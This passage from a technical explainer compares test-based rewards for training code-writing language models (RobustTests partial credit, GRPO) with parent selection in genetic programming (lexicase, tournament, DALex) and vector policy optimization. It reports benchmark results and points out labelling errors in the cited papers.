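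Sun and colleagues used the method to choose the best of about 200 finished programs per problem, not to train a model. With a version that adjusts the weights repeatedly, the chosen program was correct on 84.2% of HumanEval problems, compared with 80.5% when they simply counted passes. On MBPP the figures were 72.4% and 68.6%.

Training groups are much smaller, and on hard problems they may contain no correct program. A group might contain only B, C and E, where E is the program that multiplies the two smallest numbers. Only E passes the million-entry test. On the other four tests, E ranks below B and ties with C, so the share is 1/4. The method would discard a sound test, and B would then count as a full pass even though it is too slow.

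### A small reward for partial success

RobustTests deals with the remaining faulty tests by adding a little partial credit to the all-pass reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1.1 |
| Passes some tests | 0.1 × pass rate |
| Passes no tests | −0.1 |

The formula printed in the paper assigns 1.1 when the *number* of passed tests is 1. Read literally, it would give 1.1 to a program that passed one test out of 40 and 0.1 to a program that passed all 40. The authors must have meant the *share* of tests passed, which is 1 when a program passes them all.

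The team trained Qwen3-32B with and without the partial credit, using about 40 tests per problem and eight programs per group. The scores on LiveCodeBench were:

| Tests used in training | All-pass | With partial credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* | 65.41% | 66.30% | +0.89 |
| RobustTests without the input checker | 66.02% | 67.21% | +1.19 |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% | +0.55 |

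Partial credit helped most when the team left out the checker, as expected if partial credit makes up for faulty tests. But the gains are small, and the difference between 1.19 and 0.55 points could easily be chance. If the test set is the usual 279 problems from that period, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 0.5 to 1.3 points, however many programs the team sampled per problem.

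The team also varied the factor of 0.1. Setting it to zero clearly lowered the scores, but any value from 0.05 to 0.20 worked about equally well. GRPO's division predicts this. Take two groups of eight. In the first, one program is a full pass, four pass 90% of the tests, and three pass 50%. In the second, five pass 90% and three pass 50%. If only the factor changes, GRPO's advantages are:

| Program | Factor 0 | Factor 0.05 | Factor 0.20 |
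|---|---|---|---|
| First group, full pass | +2.65 | +2.64 | +2.63 |
| First group, passes 90% | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| First group, passes 50% | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| Second group, passes 90% | 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Second group, passes 50% | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

In the first group, the full pass dominates whatever the factor. In the second, the factor cancels unless it is zero, in which case the group gives no training signal. If the programs in the second group that pass 90% of the tests miss a full pass only because of a faulty test, they get exactly the advantage they would have had with a sound suite. The cancellation isn't exact when a program passes no tests, because that program gets a separate reward of −0.1.

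The results on Codeforces problems are harder to interpret because the paper's tables label the columns inconsistently. For the full method, one table gives a score of 38.50 and a rating of 85.99, and another swaps the two numbers. The first version is more likely to be correct, since the text reports a gain of about 3 points over earlier tests, and most of the earlier methods score between 35.4 and 35.7.

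On that reading, partial credit raised the Codeforces score by 2.18 points with the *CodeContests+* tests and by 2.24 when RobustTests was used without the checker. With the full RobustTests suites, it raised the score by 0.03.

Improving the tests had a larger effect on LiveCodeBench than changing the reward. With the all-pass reward, replacing the *CodeContests+* tests with RobustTests added 2.43 points, and the input checker accounted for 1.82 of them. Partial credit didn't fully make up for leaving out the checker. The model trained with partial credit and no checker scored 67.21%, below the 67.84% of the model trained with the checker and the all-pass reward.

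## What did evolutionary program synthesis learn from keeping test results separate?

Genetic programming is an older way to make a computer write programs. It keeps a population of perhaps a thousand programs, runs them on tests, picks some as parents, and randomly changes the parents' code to make the next generation. For more than a decade, researchers have compared picking parents by total score with picking them by separate test results. On programming problems, using separate results has usually led to more correct programs, because it preserves programs that do badly overall but pass tests that the others fail. A language model gets this benefit only if its training also changes in other ways, because an ordinary update averages away the differences between programs.

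### One selection by hand

*Tournament selection* draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error as a parent. If each test is pass-or-fail, this is the program with the highest pass rate.

*Lexicase selection* never computes a total. For each new parent, it works as follows:

1. Put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first test.
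3. Do the same with the next test, and continue until one program remains. If the tests run out first, choose one of the remaining programs at random.

Here are three programs and three tests from the largest-product problem:

| Program | Positive | Repeat | Million | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, correct but slow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C, deletes repeats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E, multiplies the two smallest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

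Suppose the random order is million, positive, repeat. Only E passes the million-entry test, so B and C drop out and E becomes the parent before the two tests it fails are used. If the order is positive, million, repeat, E drops out first. B and C both fail the million-entry test, so both stay. C then drops out on the repeat test, and B becomes the parent.

Over the six possible orders, B wins four times, E twice and C never. A tournament among all three would choose B every time. Lexicase can choose E but not C, although their pass rates are equal, because E is the best program on one test while B does at least as well as C on all of them. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) gives the general rule that a program can win only if it has the best result on some test and no program with different results does at least as well on every test.

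Researchers call a program like E a *specialist*. E may be worth keeping because it already computes one of the two products that the correct program A compares.

### Success rates on unseen tests

*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023) compared selection methods on six problems from the field's standard benchmark suites. Each run had 1,000 programs and 200 training tests. A run counted as a success only if it produced a program that passed all 200 training tests and 1,000 unseen tests.

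In some runs, each generation used only 10 of the 200 tests, a technique called *down-sampling*. Every run had the same limit of 60 million program executions, so using fewer tests left room for more generations. The ten tests were either random or "varied", meaning that the researchers chose tests that different programs passed. The number of successes in 50 runs was:

| Problem | Tournament, all tests | Lexicase, all tests | Tournament, 10 random | Lexicase, 10 random | Tournament, 10 varied | Lexicase, 10 varied |
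|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 1 | 11 | 31 | 10 | 34 | 49 |
| Fizz Buzz | 0 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 7 | 45 |
| Fuel Cost | 0 | 22 | 28 | 40 | 37 | 41 |
| Small or Large | 11 | 16 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| Middle Character | 4 | 16 | 17 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Scrabble Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total of 300 | 16 | 71 | 118 | 154 | 129 | 201 |

With all the tests, lexicase selection succeeded more than four times as often as tournament selection. Down-sampling helped both methods and reduced that ratio, but lexicase stayed ahead overall. With ten random tests, however, tournament selection did much better on the Count Odds problem.

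The same study also tried tournament selection with a reweighted total. This method, *implicit fitness sharing*, divides a program's credit for each test by the whole population's credit on that test, so rare passes count more, much as in VeRPO. It had 16 successes with all the tests, the same as the plain total, and 149 with ten varied tests, more than the plain total but fewer than lexicase. Reweighting therefore gave only part of lexicase's advantage.

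### Do specialists explain the advantage?

*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run in which one parent produced 45 correct programs in a single generation. That parent's total error was in the worst quarter of its generation, and the grandparent's was nearly the worst of all.

Tournament selection would rarely have chosen either. A program from the worse half of the population can win a tournament of seven only if all seven come from that half, which happens 0.8% of the time. Tournaments actually chose from the worse half 3.3% of the time, because many programs had tied totals. Lexicase did so 7.9% of the time.

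To test whether these choices mattered, Helmuth and his co-authors removed the programs with the worst totals before each selection, keeping between 90% and 10% of the population. On all eight problems, lexicase found significantly fewer solutions as they removed more programs. Tournament selection showed no significant trend on any of them.

Removing the low scorers also made most lexicase populations less diverse, measured by how many different sets of outputs the programs produced. But on one problem, Vector Average, diversity rose and successes still fell, so lost diversity alone can't explain the drop in successes. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing specialists, because lexicase had fewer programs to choose from. Removing the same number of programs at random would have separated the two effects.

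Keeping specialists takes a large population, and copied tests make it harder because each copy gives a test another chance to come first in the random order. With fifty extra copies of the million-entry test, E would win 51 out of 53 selections in the example above. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024), in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, used an artificial problem in which each candidate could do well on only one of 100 tests. Without copies, a population of 5,000 produced a near-perfect specialist for every test, while populations of 50 to 1,000 produced fewer specialists. Adding copies of randomly chosen tests reduced the number of specialists.

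### DALex: new weights for every parent

Ni, Ding and Spector (2024), in *DALex*, found that a weighted total can do nearly the same job as lexicase if the weights change for every selection. DALex draws a random score z(k) for each test from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then turns the scores into weights:

w(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tests j

The program with the lowest weighted error becomes the parent. Ni and colleagues used σ = 20 for programming problems, which makes the weights extremely unequal. If the scores drawn for the million-entry, positive and repeat tests are 25, 4 and −13, the million-entry test weighs about 1.3 billion times as much as the positive test. The positive test weighs about 24 million times as much as the repeat test. The later tests can then only break ties, as in lexicase. With σ near zero, the weights are nearly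 equal and B always wins.

In 100 runs per problem, again counting only programs that also passed unseen tests, the successes were:

| Problem | Lexicase | DALex |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 91 | 91 |
| Negative to Zero | 78 | 83 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 12 | 15 |

On four other problems, both methods succeeded either almost always or never. None of the differences was significant, and DALex selected parents up to five times as fast.

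Each DALex selection uses a reweighted pass rate, as does any scheme that adds up separate test scores. Ni and colleagues conclude that adding up the results does harm only when it is done once, so that every selection uses the same total.

### Was tournament selection enough?

Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* that down-sampling may make lexicase unnecessary. They tested this on symbolic regression, where programs are formulas fitted to numerical data. Exact ties are rare with such data, so they used *ε-lexicase*, a version that keeps every formula within a small margin of the best.

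They ran each method 30 times on three synthetic and four real problems. With all the data, tournament selection did significantly worse than ε-lexicase on two of the synthetic problems. When each generation used only a tenth of the data, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournament selection took around 40% less time. Down-sampling also made the tournament populations almost as diverse as the ε-lexicase ones, or more diverse.

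This fits Ni and colleagues' explanation. When each generation gets a new sample of the data, tournament selection no longer uses the same total throughout the run.

Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to symbolic regression and acknowledge that lexicase may still be better for program synthesis. Results from Boldi and colleagues, whose team shared two members with Geiger's, support that exception. With ten varied tests, lexicase had 201 successes and tournament selection had 129. The two problems may differ because a program has to pass every test, while a formula with a low average error is still useful.

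No direct reply to the critique seems to have appeared. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that lexicase beat tournament selection on 13 datasets and lost on 5, but the tournament selection it tested differs from the kind in the critique because it ranks formulas on several goals at once.

### What happens when one model replaces the population

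In genetic programming, B and E can both produce offspring, and their lines of descent stay separate. A language model has one set of parameters, so every update affects all the programs it writes afterward.

If a trainer drew new random test weights at each step, as DALex does for each parent, no test would be favored in the long run. With a group-mean baseline, each program's advantage would then average out to its ordinary pass-rate advantage, and the random weights would only add noise. For B, C and E, those averages are +0.22, −0.11 and −0.11. The specialist E would therefore become less likely at the same rate as C, whereas lexicase would give E a third of the children and C none. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this result only approximate, but it doesn't give E a separate line of descent.

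A trainer could keep a population of whole networks instead. Ni and colleagues did this with four image classifiers, using ordinary gradient training to produce variation and DALex to choose parents. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.3% for one type of network, but training took nine times as long. Such an increase would be very expensive for a large language model.

No published method seems to use lexicase itself to reward a language model for writing code. The closest is vector policy optimization (VPO), which Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, present as related to lexicase. The model writes three programs in one response, so a single response can contain several specialists. VPO draws 100 random sets of test weights, finds the best of the three programs under each set, and averages those best scores:

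reward of a response = average over w of [ max over its programs i of Σ w(k)·s(i,k) ]

Taking the maximum before the average stops the random weights from canceling. In the three-test example, a response containing B and C earns 0.67, because C never scores higher than B. Replacing C with E raises the reward to 0.75, because E scores higher than B whenever the million-entry test has more than half the weight. A response containing a program that passes every test earns 1 regardless of the other programs, so VPO rewards variety only until the model solves the problem.

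Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues separated the ingredients on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The rewards were for citing the right paragraphs and giving the right answer. The table shows the average score of the best of 3 or 30 attempts:

| Training | Best of 3 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| GRPO, random weights | 0.712 | 0.728 |
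| Three answers per response, fixed weights | 0.599 | 0.633 |
| Single answers, trained for the best of four | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| VPO | 0.742 | 0.832 |

Random weights alone made no difference, as the calculation predicts. Keeping the weights fixed and training for the best of several attempts produced most of VPO's gain over GRPO.

For programming, the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the DeepCoder problems, once with VPO and once with GRPO on the pass rate. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The team then ran each model in OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve earlier attempts. On 32 very hard problems, the VPO model kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds, while the GRPO model stopped making progress early.

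The coding experiment doesn't show how much the separate test results contributed, because it had no run that trained for the best of several attempts with fixed weights. It also had no all-pass run, and the team trained each model only once.

Specialists are easier to keep outside the model, in a stored collection of attempts. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) tries both lexicase and ranking by average test score to choose which model-written programs to repair next. *SEPO* (2026) uses lexicase to choose which prompts to improve. In both cases, the next attempt can start from the specialist's text, as in genetic programming, and the model's parameters don't change.
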